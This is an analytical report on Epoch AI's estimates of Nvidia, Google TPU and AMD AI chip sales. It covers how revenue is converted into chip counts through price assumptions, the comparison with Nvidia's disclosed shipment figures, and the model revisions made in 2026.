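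Price is the main source of uncertainty here. Changing the software and cloud share from 3% to 1% or 5% moves the total by only about 2%. Raising the B300's price from the bottom of its range, $38,000, to the top, $49,000, lowers the estimated number of B300s from 697,000 to 541,000.

The last step is to assign the chips to calendar quarters by spreading them evenly over the days of the fiscal quarter. Of this quarter's 91 days, 65 fall before 1 October, so the July–September entry for the B300 includes 65/91 of the 630,000 chips, or about 450,000. It also includes about 91,000 chips from the first 27 days of July, which belong to Nvidia's previous fiscal quarter. Together these make up the 541,000 in the database.

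The other 180,000 B300s are in the entry for October to December 2025. In the January data this entry stops at 26 October, and Epoch AI marks it as incomplete. Someone who overlooked the mark would think B300 sales had fallen by two thirds. When sales are rising, spreading the chips evenly across a quarter also puts slightly too many early in the quarter.

### The check against Jensen Huang's figures

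In late 2025 Huang disclosed how many Hopper and Blackwell chips Nvidia had shipped through October, excluding China, so outsiders can test the model against those figures.

Huang's slide gave 4 million Hoppers and 6 million Blackwell GPUs. In the database's terms, those 6 million GPUs are 3 million Blackwell chips, because Nvidia had started to count each die as a GPU and a B200 or B300 has two dies (separate pieces of silicon joined in one package). Small print on the slide explained that Blackwell has two GPUs per chip. By this count, an NVL72 rack contains 144 GPUs, although it holds 72 of what nearly everyone else calls a chip.

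| Generation, outside China | Huang's figure | Epoch AI's model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (H100 and H200) | 4 million | 4.3 million | 8% above |
| Blackwell (B200 and B300) | 3 million | 2.54 million | 15% below |

This is a good result for a count based on revenue and press reports about prices. Rounding alone could explain the Hopper difference, since Huang may have rounded 4.3 million down to 4 million. It probably doesn't explain the Blackwell difference, because the model's 2.54 million chips contain about 5.1 million dies, and the chief executive of a listed company is unlikely to round that up to 6 million.

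The Blackwell figure of 3 million is also hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's stated uncertainty. The upper bounds of the 90% intervals for all Blackwell entries in Epoch AI's data total 2.97 million, which is slightly too low even though it assumes that every estimate is too low at once. The intervals for Blackwell are probably too narrow, or their central values too low.

Epoch AI suggests several causes but doesn't try to settle the matter. One is that it assigned too much revenue to Hopper and too little to Blackwell. This could explain part of the gap at most, because the 300,000 or so extra Hoppers are worth about $9 billion at the model's prices, enough to buy roughly 220,000 of the about 460,000 missing Blackwells.

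Another possible cause is that the model's Blackwell prices are too high. The model assigns about $100 billion of revenue to Blackwell, so 3 million chips would mean an average price of about $33,000, compared with $39,000 in the model. Even if the B200 and the B300 both sold at the bottom of their estimated price ranges, the count would reach only 2.87 million. Reaching 3 million would require prices lower than Epoch AI considers likely, or some other error as well.

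The mix of products may account for some of the rest. Epoch AI prices every B200 and B300 as part of a GB200 or GB300 system, but Nvidia also sells them for ordinary servers at slightly lower prices, along with the still cheaper B100. If these made up a sizable share of sales, the true number of chips would be higher than the estimate. The model may also overstate the GB300's share, which would make the estimate too low because the GB300 costs more than the GB200.

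Nvidia attributed a fall in its gross margin over the year to the change from selling Hopper systems to selling "full-scale datacenter solutions" with Blackwell. This suggests that more of its revenue per chip now comes from other hardware. Allowing for that would require a higher price per chip, which would reduce the count further and make the gap harder to explain.

Like Huang's figure, a separate statement by Nvidia suggests that the model counts too few Blackwells. By April 2025, hyperscalers were installing almost 1,000 NVL72 racks a week, or nearly 72,000 chips. At that pace, they would install about 940,000 chips in a 13-week quarter, but the Epoch AI data imply only about 660,000 Blackwells for the quarter from May to July. This is weak evidence, because the pace may not have lasted and some racks may have come from earlier deliveries.

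Using Huang's counts instead of the model's would raise the world total modestly. These two generations would come to about 11.6 million H100e instead of 10.7 million, an increase of 8%. The increase would be smaller if many of the missing chips were B100s or B200s in ordinary servers, because those chips are slower than the GB200, whose speed Epoch AI uses.

### What the Hopper revenue suggests about prices

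Huang also said that the 4 million Hoppers had brought in $100 billion, or $25,000 each. Epoch AI attributes about $126 billion of Nvidia's revenue to Hopper. At $25,000 each, that would be 5 million chips, and Huang seems unlikely to have described 5 million as 4 million. At an average price nearer $30,000, it would be about 4.2 million.

Epoch AI therefore had to choose between the disclosed price and the disclosed count, and the price ranges it used brought its estimate closer to the count. Several things could explain the extra $26 billion. Huang may have rounded the revenue down or left out server revenue. Some may have come from the L40, although one analyst forecast only $2 to $3 billion of L40 sales in 2023. Epoch AI may also have assigned too little revenue to the A100, Blackwell or software.

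The difference may be larger than this. In the same keynote, Huang compared Hopper's $100 billion with $500 billion in expected revenue from Blackwell and its successor, Rubin. Nvidia later clarified, according to Wccftech, that the $500 billion includes networking. If the Hopper figure does too, then Hopper's compute revenue was below $100 billion and the average price was below $25,000. That price would be closer to SemiAnalysis' low prices, and the model would be assigning Hopper even more surplus revenue than it seems to.

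The database's cost column uses yet another price, a flat $25,000 for every H100 and H200, which gives about $108 billion for 4.3 million chips. So the column can't be used to recover the revenue that went into the model.

### The January 2026 code error

On 29 January 2026, three weeks after the launch, Epoch AI disclosed an error in its Nvidia code. The code had used higher chip prices for 2024 and 2025 than Epoch AI intended. Higher prices mean fewer chips for the same revenue, so the published counts were too low under the assumptions Epoch AI described.

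Correcting the code raised the estimated number of H100s and H200s above what Nvidia appeared to have sold, based on Huang's disclosure. Epoch AI therefore raised its price assumptions slightly, which nearly cancelled the correction's effect on the cumulative count of these chips.

Traces of the change remain in the documentation. It describes the H800's price range of $25,000 to $35,000 as identical to the H100's, but the H100's range for 2022 and 2023 now starts at $27,000. It also lists the average H100 price for 2022 as about $29,600, which is the geometric mean of $25,000 and $35,000. The H100's range therefore probably started at $25,000 before the revision. For 2024 and 2025, the notes beside the prices give Huang's disclosure as one reason for raising them.

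Adjusting prices to match Huang's figure probably made the Hopper count more accurate, because Huang knows how many chips Nvidia has sold and press reports about prices are much weaker evidence. But his figure can no longer serve as an independent check on that count. Epoch AI writes that Nvidia's disclosures corroborate its estimates, but the Hopper estimate agrees with them partly because Epoch AI chose prices that would make it agree.

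The model's close agreement with Huang's figure is still some evidence that its other inputs are sound, because Epoch AI had to keep its prices within a plausible distance of reported ones. Even so, the model's count is 8% above Huang's. If the revenue data or the division among chips had been badly wrong, a slight change in price would not have brought the count so close.

The Blackwell comparison is a better test. The changelog describes the price revision as a response to the H100 and H200 count, whereas Epoch AI left its Blackwell estimate 15% below Huang's figure even though lower prices would have closed some of the gap. The 15% is therefore a more realistic guide than the 8% to how far the method can miss for a generation whose chip numbers Nvidia has not disclosed. It comes from a single comparison, though, and the error for the next generation could be smaller or larger.

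Huang's totals also leave parts of the model untested. They don't break sales down by quarter, so they can't confirm the growth rate. They also exclude the A800, H800 and H20, the versions Nvidia made for China. Reuters reported in February 2025 that analysts put 2024 H20 shipments at about 1 million chips, close to the 963,000 in Epoch AI's data. This match is limited support, because the analysts' revenue figure of more than $12 billion implies about the same price per chip that Epoch AI uses.

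Epoch AI has since built a model of the supply of chip components, including high-bandwidth memory and TSMC's advanced packaging. The model compares how much of each component manufacturers produced with how much the counted chips would have needed. In principle this could reveal a large overcount, because Nvidia can't sell more chips than there is memory for. But Epoch AI takes the number of chips from the same sales database, so the model doesn't provide an independent count.

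### Nvidia's results since the estimate

The method still works for later quarters, but revenue has grown quickly. Nvidia (2026) reported data-center revenue of $89.0 billion for the quarter to 26 July 2026. For the following quarter, Nvidia reported $107.6 billion, more than twice the $51.2 billion of a year earlier. If compute made up 84% of data-center revenue, as it did a year earlier, it brought in about $90 billion in that quarter, nearly as much as the model's estimate of all Blackwell revenue through October 2025.

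Turning that revenue into a chip count requires new price estimates, because Epoch AI's price ranges for Blackwell don't cover Vera Rubin. Nvidia is now shipping Vera Rubin NVL72 racks to several cloud companies, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Any totals Nvidia announces for Rubin will probably need halving too, since the two-GPUs-per-chip rule in the small print on Huang's slide applied to both generations.

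The same filing splits data-center revenue by type of customer, with $60.1 billion from hyperscalers and $47.5 billion from other cloud companies, industry and businesses. This split helps estimate who owns the chips, but counting them still depends on separating compute revenue from networking revenue. Nvidia forecasts $130 billion in total revenue for the next quarter, assuming no data-center compute sales to China. That quarter has an extra week, so a conversion to calendar quarters should spread its chips over 98 days instead of 91.

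After the January correction, the next entry in Epoch AI's changelog, dated 23 March 2026, concerns only Amazon's chips. In April, Epoch AI added estimates of Nvidia chips smuggled into China to its separate data on chip owners. This changed its estimates of who holds Nvidia's chips, but not of how many Nvidia sold.

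## Finding which Nvidia chips the sales consist of

Nvidia doesn't regularly publish a breakdown of its revenue by chip. Its executives give parts of it when they present quarterly results to investors, and Epoch AI infers the rest.

Nvidia gave dollar amounts or percentages for some quarters and only a description for others. In early 2023, for example, it described H100 revenue as "much higher" than A100 revenue. For the chips Nvidia made for China, Epoch AI relies partly on regional sales. China accounted for 19% of data-center sales when the A800 and H800 were legal to export, so Epoch AI assigns those two chips about 20% of revenue.

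The evidence is better for the change from Hopper to Blackwell:

| Quarter ending | Nvidia's statements | Epoch AI's inference |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Blackwell brought in $11 billion | Blackwell was about a third of data-center revenue |
| April 2025 | Blackwell was "nearly 70%" of compute revenue; the H20 brought in $4.6 billion | The H20 was about 13% |
| July 2025 | The B300 had brought in "tens of billions" of dollars | The B300 was perhaps half of Blackwell revenue |
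| October 2025 | The B300 was about two thirds of Blackwell revenue; Hopper brought in about $2 billion | Blackwell was nearly all the rest |

In the April quarter, for example, if Blackwell was 70% of compute revenue and the H20 13%, about 17% is left for the H100, the H200 and software. This fits the 15 to 20% that Epoch AI assigns to the H100 and H200 for the first half of 2025. That quarter, Nvidia described the transition to Blackwell as "nearly complete", but H100 and H200 sales rose slightly in the next quarter.

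The estimate for the July quarter is the weakest of the four. The chip counts in Epoch AI's table of 28 January 2026 imply that Epoch split Blackwell revenue evenly, with about $13 billion each for the B200 and the B300. Taken literally, Nvidia's "tens of billions" for the B300 would mean at least $20 billion, or three quarters of the Blackwell total. But the B300's share was only two thirds a quarter later, when it should have been higher because the B300 was replacing the B200, so Nvidia was probably speaking loosely.

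### How far the B300 result rests on Nvidia's word

Nvidia's statements alone show that the B300 brought in most of the company's compute revenue in the quarter to October 2025. In the worked example for that quarter, the B300 accounted for $26.5 billion, or 62% of the total.

In that calculation, only the 3% deduction for software and cloud services comes from Epoch AI, and it barely changes the result. The B300 would fall below half of compute revenue only if its share of Blackwell were under 54%, which is too low to be described as two thirds. Constellation Research's *Nvidia's Q3 stellar as data center revenue up 66%* also quotes Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, calling Blackwell Ultra (Nvidia's name for the B300 generation) "our leading architecture across all customer categories".

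To convert revenue into computing power, Epoch AI needs the relative prices of the two Blackwell chips. It assumes that a B300 costs about 16% more than a B200, so the B300's two thirds of Blackwell revenue corresponds to about 63% of Blackwell chips. Both chips have the same H100e rating, so the B300 also supplies about 63% of Blackwell's computing power. The B300 would have to cost twice as much as the B200 for the two to supply equal computing power. An error that raised or lowered both prices by the same percentage would not change the split, so Epoch AI's apparent undercount of Blackwell chips is not a serious problem for this result.

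The B300 finding is about as reliable as Nvidia's statement to its investors, because Epoch AI's model converts that statement into chip counts without adding independent evidence.

### Most of the computing power or most of the revenue

In its January announcement, Epoch AI wrote that the B300 accounted for most of the computing capacity Nvidia was selling. The Decoder reported instead that the B300 generated most of Nvidia's AI revenue, and that the H100 had dropped below 10%.

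Epoch AI's announcement contains neither the revenue claim nor the 10% figure. The Decoder credits Epoch AI's data in general, so the wording could come from another Epoch AI post or from The Decoder's reading of the database.

Both versions can be tested on the January table, whose last complete quarter is July to September 2025. The percentages below are calculated from that table and cover only Nvidia's chips.

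| Chip | Share of spending | Share of computing power | Share of units |
|---|---|---|---|
| B300 | 59% | 58% | 52% |
| B200 | 33% | 37% | 34% |
| H100 and H200 | 8% | 5% | 12% |
| H20 | 1% | 0.1% | 2% |

The B300 has a majority on all three measures, so both versions are correct about it. The claim about the H100 holds for spending and computing power but not for units, since H100s and H200s still made up 12% of the chips. Epoch AI counts the H100 and H200 together, so the H100's own share must be lower than the combined figures.

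"AI revenue" is a little ambiguous, because Nvidia also sells networking equipment for AI. The B300's $26.5 billion was 52% of Nvidia's total data-center revenue of $51.2 billion in the quarter to October. This is still a majority, and the share would be larger if the B300 figure included the networking equipment in B300 racks.

The calendar quarter also spans two of Nvidia's fiscal quarters. More than half of the H100s and H200s in the July–September entries come from the first 27 days of July, when Hopper was still selling well in Epoch AI's model. In the fiscal quarter that followed, Hopper brought in $2 billion, about 5% of compute revenue.

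The July estimate also depends on Epoch AI's guess that the B300 made up half of Blackwell revenue. If it made up only a third that month, its share of the computing power sold from July through September would be 54% instead of 58%. If chips were rated by total processing performance, which counts the B300's faster 4-bit arithmetic, the share would rise to about 67%.

### Why the H100 still mattered

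The H100 had only a small share of sales in The Decoder's report by the end of 2025, but chips sold earlier still count toward the stock. In the same January table, H100s and H200s make up about 38% of the computing power of all the Nvidia chips sold from 2022 to October 2025. The B200 makes up about 36% and the B300 about 21%, and the rest comes from older chips and those made for China.

The difference is even larger in number of chips. Nvidia had sold about 4.3 million H100s and H200s over three years, compared with fewer than a million B300s in about six months. The H100 and H200 made up about 45% of all the Nvidia chips in the table, and the B300 made up 10%.

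These are shares of chips sold, and some of the older ones have presumably failed or gone out of use. According to VectorShift, Nvidia told investors in November 2025 that its installed chips were fully utilized, including those of the Ampere generation, which preceded Hopper. Nvidia has an interest in saying so, because buyers will pay more for chips they expect to last. But most H100s were less than two years old then, so the great majority were probably still running.

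The sales share describes what AI companies were buying in late 2025, but the stock share is much closer to what they were running.

### From Hopper to Blackwell to Rubin

The next table shows how Nvidia's sales moved from one chip to the next. The percentages are again calculations, based on Epoch AI's January table up to September 2025 and, for the last quarter, on a later Epoch AI analysis of performance per dollar.

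| Quarter | H20 | H100 and H200 | B200 | B300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | 14% | 86% | – | – |
| October–December 2024 | 14% | 60% | 26% | – |
| January–March 2025 | 14% | 26% | 61% | – |
| April–June 2025 | 6% | 17% | 49% | 28% |
| July–September 2025 | 1% | 8% | 33% | 59% |
| October–December 2025 | – | 1% | 32% | 67% |

The B200 and the B300 each reached a majority of spending in their second quarter in the table. Sales of each chip probably started more abruptly than the table suggests. Because Epoch AI spreads sales evenly, the table includes about 215,000 B300s sold between 28 April and the end of June 2025, although Epoch AI's timeline has the chip first shipping in the middle of the year.

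The figures for the last quarter are less reliable than the earlier ones. Spending on the H100 and H200 is $0.61 billion. The January table lists 23,295 of these chips for 1 to 26 October, which would cost the same amount at Epoch AI's price of $26,000 each, so Epoch AI seems to have assumed that Nvidia sold none after 26 October. For the rest of the quarter, the B300 accounts for almost exactly two thirds of the spending, so Epoch AI may have carried forward the split from the previous fiscal quarter.

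If these figures are roughly right, the H100 and H200 together had fallen to about 32% of Nvidia's cumulative computing power by the end of 2025, and the B300 had risen to about 28%. Closing that gap would take about 200,000 more B300s, or less than a month of sales at the late-2025 rate, so the B300 probably overtook the H100 and H200 early in 2026.

The B300's share of sales since then is harder to estimate. Epoch AI ended its spending series with the last quarter of 2025 because its sales estimates for later quarters were incomplete. Blackwell as a whole must have supplied nearly all of Nvidia's compute revenue in the first half of 2026, since Hopper sales were already small and Rubin sales had not begun. The H200 is a possible exception, because Epoch AI expected Nvidia to sell it in China in 2026. Those sales were probably small, at least in the second half of the year, because Nvidia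 assumed no data-center compute revenue from China in its forecast for the quarter to October.

Rubin first appears in Nvidia's revenue in the quarter from 27 July to 25 October 2026. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia had recognized no Rubin sales by the end of the previous quarter, although Nvidia said in its results for that quarter that its Vera Rubin systems were "ramping into full production" and already running at several partners. Epoch AI's model counts a chip only once it brings in revenue, so it leaves those systems out of that quarter's total.

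As shipments of Vera Rubin systems began, Tom's Hardware reported Nvidia's forecast of $20 billion in Q3 sales (*Nvidia expects to sell $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems in Q3*). Nvidia met that forecast, according to *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026). The $20 billion was about 19% of the quarter's $107.6 billion in data-center revenue. Nvidia called this the fastest product ramp in its history, and Rubin's sales were well above Blackwell's $11 billion in the quarter to January 2025. But that $11 billion was about a third of data-center revenue at the time, so Rubin has so far taken over a smaller share of Nvidia's sales.

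Rubin's sales have also mostly added to Blackwell's rather than replaced them. Excluding Rubin, data-center revenue was about $87.6 billion, only slightly less than the previous quarter's $89.0 billion. Most of the remaining revenue came from Blackwell chips and the networking equipment sold with them, so Blackwell was still Nvidia's main product in late 2026.

Kerravala (2026) reports in *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* that hyperscalers brought Vera Rubin into production in about a month, half the time the first Blackwell racks took. If so, the gap between chips sold and chips running should be smaller for Rubin.

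Rubin's share of computing power is still unknown. Nvidia gave neither the number of systems shipped nor their average price, as Blackwood (2026) points out in *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion*. The $20 billion may also include networking, which Epoch AI would have to subtract before counting chips. If Epoch AI spreads these sales evenly over the fiscal quarter, as it has before, it will assign nearly 75% of them to July to September 2026, even if Nvidia shipped most of the systems in October.

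## Counting Google's and AMD's chips from partial accounts

For Google and AMD, Epoch AI has to estimate the revenue from AI chips before it can divide by a price.

### From Broadcom's revenue to Google's spending

Google designs the overall architecture of a TPU. Broadcom turns this into a physical design, orders the chips from TSMC and sells them to Google. What Google pays is therefore part of Broadcom's revenue, and Epoch AI isolates it in two steps:

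TPU spending = Broadcom's AI chip revenue × the share from custom processors × Google's share of those

Broadcom's AI chip revenue was $12.2 billion in fiscal 2024, including networking chips. Its executives have said that custom AI processors, which Broadcom calls XPUs, make up about 65 to 70% of AI chip revenue, or $8 to $8.5 billion that year. The main XPU customers were Google and Meta. Meta reported paying Broadcom about $987 million that year, which leaves $7 to $7.5 billion for Google. Google's share was slightly larger if some of Meta's payments were for networking chips.

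In fiscal 2025 Broadcom's AI chip revenue was almost exactly $20 billion, and 65% of that is $13 billion. Epoch AI had no figure from Meta to subtract this time, so it compared three estimates of Google's part:

- Google's capital spending grew by roughly 75%, from $52 billion to between $91 and $93 billion. If its TPU spending grew as fast, it reached $12 to $13 billion.
- Some estimates gave Google about 90% of Broadcom's custom-processor revenue, or $12 billion.
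- Other analysts' models put the figure at $11 to $13 billion.

The capital-spending estimate is the weakest, because that money also pays for buildings and Nvidia chips, and its upper end would leave nothing for Broadcom's other customers. But the three estimates agree fairly well on about $12 billion, and a 10% error here would be small compared with the errors in the later steps.

The published data match these inputs. The TPU costs in Epoch AI's January table add up to about $7.2 billion for Broadcom's fiscal 2024 and $11.8 billion for fiscal 2025. Broadcom's fiscal year ends around the start of November, so the table's TPU entries for October to December 2025 cover only about a month.

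### What Google pays for a TPU

Epoch AI estimates what each TPU version costs to make and then adds Broadcom's margin. The production cost has four parts:

- The processor. Epoch AI uses reported prices for silicon wafers, analysts' estimates of the chip's size, and an allowance for the share of chips that turn out defective.
- The high-bandwidth memory stacked beside it, at reported memory prices.
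- Advanced packaging, in which TSMC joins the processor and the memory. Epoch AI infers this cost from TSMC's revenue and capacity.
- Power delivery, the circuit board, assembly and testing.

Networking is not included, because Broadcom counts it outside its custom-processor revenue.

The price follows from the gross margin, the share of the price that Broadcom keeps after production costs:

price to Google = production cost ÷ (1 − gross margin)

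A chip that costs $1,000 to make sells for $2,500 at a 60% margin. Epoch AI uses a margin of 50 to 65%, and the evidence for it is mixed. In early 2024 Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, said custom chips could earn close to the company's overall margin, then about 75%. In 2025 Broadcom said custom chips earned less than the company average, and the bank UBS estimated 55%. In early 2026 Tan rejected a suggestion of 45 to 50% and said the AI business would be fairly consistent with the rest of Broadcom's chip business, which had a 68% margin that quarter. Epoch AI took this to mean 60 to 65%.

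The TPU v7 costs an estimated $4,600 to $5,500 to make. The next table shows the formula's results for the ends and middle of both ranges.

| Gross margin | Price if the chip costs $4,600 | $5,050 | $5,500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $9,200 | $10,100 | $11,000 |
| 57.5% | $10,800 | $11,900 | $12,900 |
| 65% | $13,100 | $14,400 | $15,700 |

Epoch AI's median price is $12,000, with a range of $9,800 to $14,700. This range is narrower than the table's because Epoch AI runs a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws each uncertain input at random and rarely combines the lowest cost with the lowest margin or the highest cost with the highest margin. The margin is the bigger source of error, since varying it across its full range changes the price by 43%, compared with 20% for the production cost.

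Outside estimates of the v7's price are $8,000 from a semiconductor research firm, $12,000 from The Information, and $13,000 from one analyst. The research firm's prices for three older versions are close to Epoch AI's, so its estimate deserves some weight. But with Epoch AI's figure for production cost, a price of $8,000 would mean a margin of about 37%, well below the level Tan rejected. A 50% margin at that price would require the v7 to cost only $4,000 to make.

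The production costs could also become outdated. Memory rose from 52% of the component cost of AI chips in early 2024 to 63% by May 2026, according to *Venkat Somala*, Epoch AI's page listing that researcher's work. If Broadcom passes higher memory prices on to Google, the same revenue will correspond to fewer chips than the prices used here imply.

### Why the mix of versions matters most

Broadcom's revenue doesn't show which TPU versions Google bought. The versions differ so much in speed per dollar that the mix matters more than any other input. The next table shows what $1 billion would buy at Epoch AI's median prices.

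| Version | Median price | Chips per $1 billion | H100e per $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| v4 | $3,400 | 294,000 | 41,000 |
| v5e | $2,700 | 370,000 | 74,000 |
| v5p | $6,000 | 167,000 | 77,000 |
| v6e | $4,100 | 244,000 | 226,000 |
| v7 | $12,000 | 83,000 | 194,000 |

A dollar spent on the v6e buys three times as much computing power as one spent on the v5e, but two thirds as many chips, so the estimate depends on which chips Google bought. Broadcom's AI revenue was $5.2 billion in May to July 2025, according to Constellation Research's *Broadcom delivers a strong Q3, cites custom AI chips, networking, VMware* (2025). Taking 65% of that for custom processors and 90% of the result for Google leaves $3.0 billion. That would buy about 740,000 v6e chips (690,000 H100e) or 1.1 million v5e chips (220,000 H100e). The January table is close to the all-v6e case, with 660,000 v6e chips in April–June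 and 730,000 in July–September.

Google publishes little about its mix of TPU versions, so Epoch AI relies heavily on conversations with TPU experts and analysts. They described Google as producing one version at a time and switching quickly to the next. Nvidia's generations, by contrast, overlap for several quarters. Google's switches happen separately within two kinds of TPU that it makes in parallel, cheaper ones mainly for inference (the v4, v5e and v6e) and larger ones for training (the v5p and v7). Google Cloud's announcements help to date the switches, but only roughly. For example, v5e production reached meaningful volumes months before Google offered a preview in August 2023.

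The estimates are least certain when Google is switching from one TPU version to another. For the v6e's first quarter, July to September 2024, Epoch AI's 90% interval runs from 16,000 to 72,000 chips, so the upper bound is more than four times the lower. By April to June 2025, when almost every new TPU was a v6e, the upper bound was only 1.6 times the lower.

The model's written description and its data differ on the v5p, and the data is the better guide for anyone rebuilding the model. According to the description, v5p production continued at a fairly constant level through fiscal 2025. In the January table, it falls from 134,000 chips in the last quarter of 2024 to 32,000 in the second quarter of 2025, and then to none. If Google had kept buying 134,000 a quarter through September 2025 and spent correspondingly less on the v6e, its total would be about 250,000 H100e lower, or 8%.

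### The revision of January 2026

On 29 January 2026, after feedback from experts, Epoch AI revised its TPU model to assume faster switches between generations. The model now assumes that v5e production ends by the end of 2024, and that the v6e, which enters production in the third quarter of that year, makes up most of production by early 2025. Epoch AI also narrowed its range for Broadcom's margin from 50–70% to 50–65% for the years after fiscal 2023.

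These changes raised the estimated computing power of Google's TPUs by 36%, but the number of chips by only 5% and their cost by 3%. The revised table contains about 5.7 million TPUs with the combined computing power of 3.1 million H100s, so the earlier version must have had about 5.4 million TPUs with the computing power of 2.3 million H100s.

The gap between 36% and 5% exists because two changes had nearly offsetting effects on the chip count, but both raised computing power. Moving money from the v5e to the v6e reduces the number of chips, because a v6e costs about one and a half times as much, but it adds computing power, because a v6e is nearly five times as fast. Lower margins mean lower prices, so the same money buys more chips. After the revision, the v6e makes up 40% of the TPUs in the table but 68% of their computing power.

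The revised mix is probably better than the old one, since the change followed comments from people who know TPU production. But outsiders can't check it, because Google has released no count of TPUs comparable to the Jensen Huang disclosure that let them test the Nvidia model. The model's estimate moved by 36% within three weeks of its launch, with almost no change in spending. It could move by a similar amount again if new evidence about the mix appeared, while the unit count is more stable but less useful.

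### TPU shipments in 2026

Somala and You (2026), in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, estimate that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, about 65% more than in the second. The computing power of these shipments grew faster, doubling to 2 million H100e, because a larger share of the chips were recent ones. Second-quarter shipments were therefore about 485,000 chips, or 1 million H100e.

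The third quarter here may be Broadcom's fiscal quarter, which ended on 31 July, since Broadcom had reported no later results when Epoch AI published the finding on 4 November. The comparison with earlier years below is therefore approximate. The older figures are sums from the January table.

| Quarter | TPUs | H100e | H100e per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2023 | 260,000 | 51,000 | 0.20 |
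| July–September 2024 | 559,000 | 183,000 | 0.33 |
| July–September 2025 | 781,000 | 796,000 | 1.02 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | about 800,000 | about 2 million | about 2.5 |

The number of TPUs Google had hardly grew between 2025 and 2026, but their computing power grew two and a half times. Anyone tracking only the number of chips would think the program had stalled.

The average of 2.5 H100e per chip is slightly above the v7's rating of 2.33. The difference could come from rounding or from the inclusion of a newer chip. Broadcom began production shipments of the TPU 8i during its fiscal third quarter, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*.

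These numbers are hard to reconcile with Google's projection of 4.3 million TPU shipments for 2026, reported in The Next Web's *Google splits its next TPU in two*. Shipments in the second and third quarters total about 1.3 million, so about 3 million would have to ship in the other two. Part of the gap could be TPUs that Google gets through other companies. The Next Web reports that Google was in talks with Marvell, which could become its third TPU design partner. Epoch AI's finding covers only Broadcom's shipments, and a model based on Broadcom's revenue will miss more of Google's chips if other partners take over some of the work.

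### Direct sales to other companies

Until 2026, Google was the only direct buyer of TPUs. By August 2025, it had decided to sell complete systems to several outside customers, according to Patel and Xie's *TPUv7* (2025). ASCII's *Anthropic's $21B Broadcom Order Signals TPU Momentum vs Nvidia* (2025) reports that the AI developer Anthropic then ordered $10 billion of TPU v7s from Broadcom, and later another $11 billion. Under these orders, Broadcom delivers full server racks, not just chips.

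When chips are sold in racks, dividing revenue by the price of a chip can overstate the number sold, because the revenue also covers the rack's other parts. Dividing $10 billion by $12,000 gives about 830,000 chips. But SemiAnalysis put Anthropic's direct purchases at around 400,000 TPUs in November 2025, before news of the second order. If those 400,000 are the first order, Anthropic paid about $25,000 per chip, with the amount above $12,000 going to the other parts of the rack, and the division would count about twice as many chips as it bought. For Nvidia's racks, Epoch AI can at least leave out the networking revenue.

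SemiAnalysis also reports that Anthropic committed to renting more than 600,000 TPUs through Google's cloud. Google buys those chips, so its spending with Broadcom already includes them, and adding them to the total would count them twice. The TPUs that Anthropic owns should also be counted under Google, which designed them.

Broadcom's revenue is also becoming harder to divide among its customers. In 2024 Epoch AI could subtract one number for Meta. By Broadcom's fiscal third quarter of 2026, its shipments to Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta were all increasing, according to Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4*. OpenAI and Meta were buying chips of their own design, not TPUs. HSBC estimated that Google would provide 78% of Broadcom's custom-chip revenue in 2026, but that share is usable only if it is clear whether Anthropic's racks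 count as Google's.

Broadcom's AI chip revenue for the quarter was $16.7 billion, according to TIKR's *Google, Anthropic, and OpenAI Just Locked In Broadcom's Q3 Earnings Through 2028*. If custom processors were still 65% of that, they brought in about $10.9 billion. At the earlier assumption of $12,000 each, 800,000 TPUs would account for $9.6 billion and leave $1.3 billion for the rest of Anthropic's racks and all of OpenAI's and Meta's chips. That seems too little, so custom processors have probably become a larger share of Broadcom's AI revenue. If Somala and You's quarter runs to September, more revenue would be available for those other chips, because Broadcom forecast $21.7 billion for the following fiscal quarter.

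The database's cost column will also change meaning. So far it has shown what Google pays Broadcom, but once outside sales begin, Epoch AI plans to use the average price paid by all TPU customers. This will make the cost per chip jump even if Google's own price stays the same. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, writes that OpenAI also plans to buy TPUs and that Oracle will rent them out.

### Separating AMD's AI chips from its server processors

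AMD reports one data-center revenue figure that covers both its Instinct AI chips and its EPYC server processors. It has also said that Instinct brought in more than $5 billion in 2024, and that quarterly sales of its MI300 chips first passed $1 billion in April–June of that year. Epoch AI worked from these two disclosures and estimated the other quarters so that the year came to about $5 billion.

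| Quarter | Data-center revenue | Instinct's share | Instinct revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–March 2024 | $2.34 billion | about 30% | about $0.7 billion |
| April–June 2024 | $2.83 billion | about 36% | over $1 billion |
| July–September 2024 | $3.55 billion | about 42% | about $1.5 billion |
| October–December 2024 | $3.86 billion | about 47% | about $1.8 billion |
| January–March 2025 | $3.67 billion | 35–45% | $1.3–1.7 billion |
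| April–June 2025 | $3.24 billion | 25–40% | $0.8–1.3 billion |
| July–September 2025 | $4.34 billion | 40–53% | $1.7–2.4 billion |

The 2024 total is fairly secure, but there is no comparable figure to support the 2025 estimate. Epoch AI lowered Instinct's share for the first half of 2025 because demand for the new MI325X was weak and US export controls stopped sales of the MI308, the version for China, which led to an $800 million charge. The share rises again in the third quarter with the launch of the MI350 series. Elsewhere in the same documentation, Epoch AI gives a different range for that quarter, 35–50%, but the chips in the January table would cost about $2.06 billion, or 47% of the segment's revenue, which fits either range.

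Epoch AI then divides Instinct revenue among the models and by their prices, which come mostly from analysts and the press.

| Model | Price range | H100e per $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| MI250X | $8,000–12,000 | 19,000 |
| MI300A | $6,000–7,500 | 148,000 |
| MI300X | $10,000–15,000 | 106,000 |
| MI325X | $10,000–20,000 | 88,000 |
| MI350X | $22,000–25,000 | 99,000 |
| MI355X | $25,000–30,000 | 92,000 |

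The last column uses the single price per model in the January table. The low end for the MI300X reflects a report that Microsoft pays about $10,000. The MI300A's price comes from dividing the cost of the El Capitan supercomputer by the number of chips in it.

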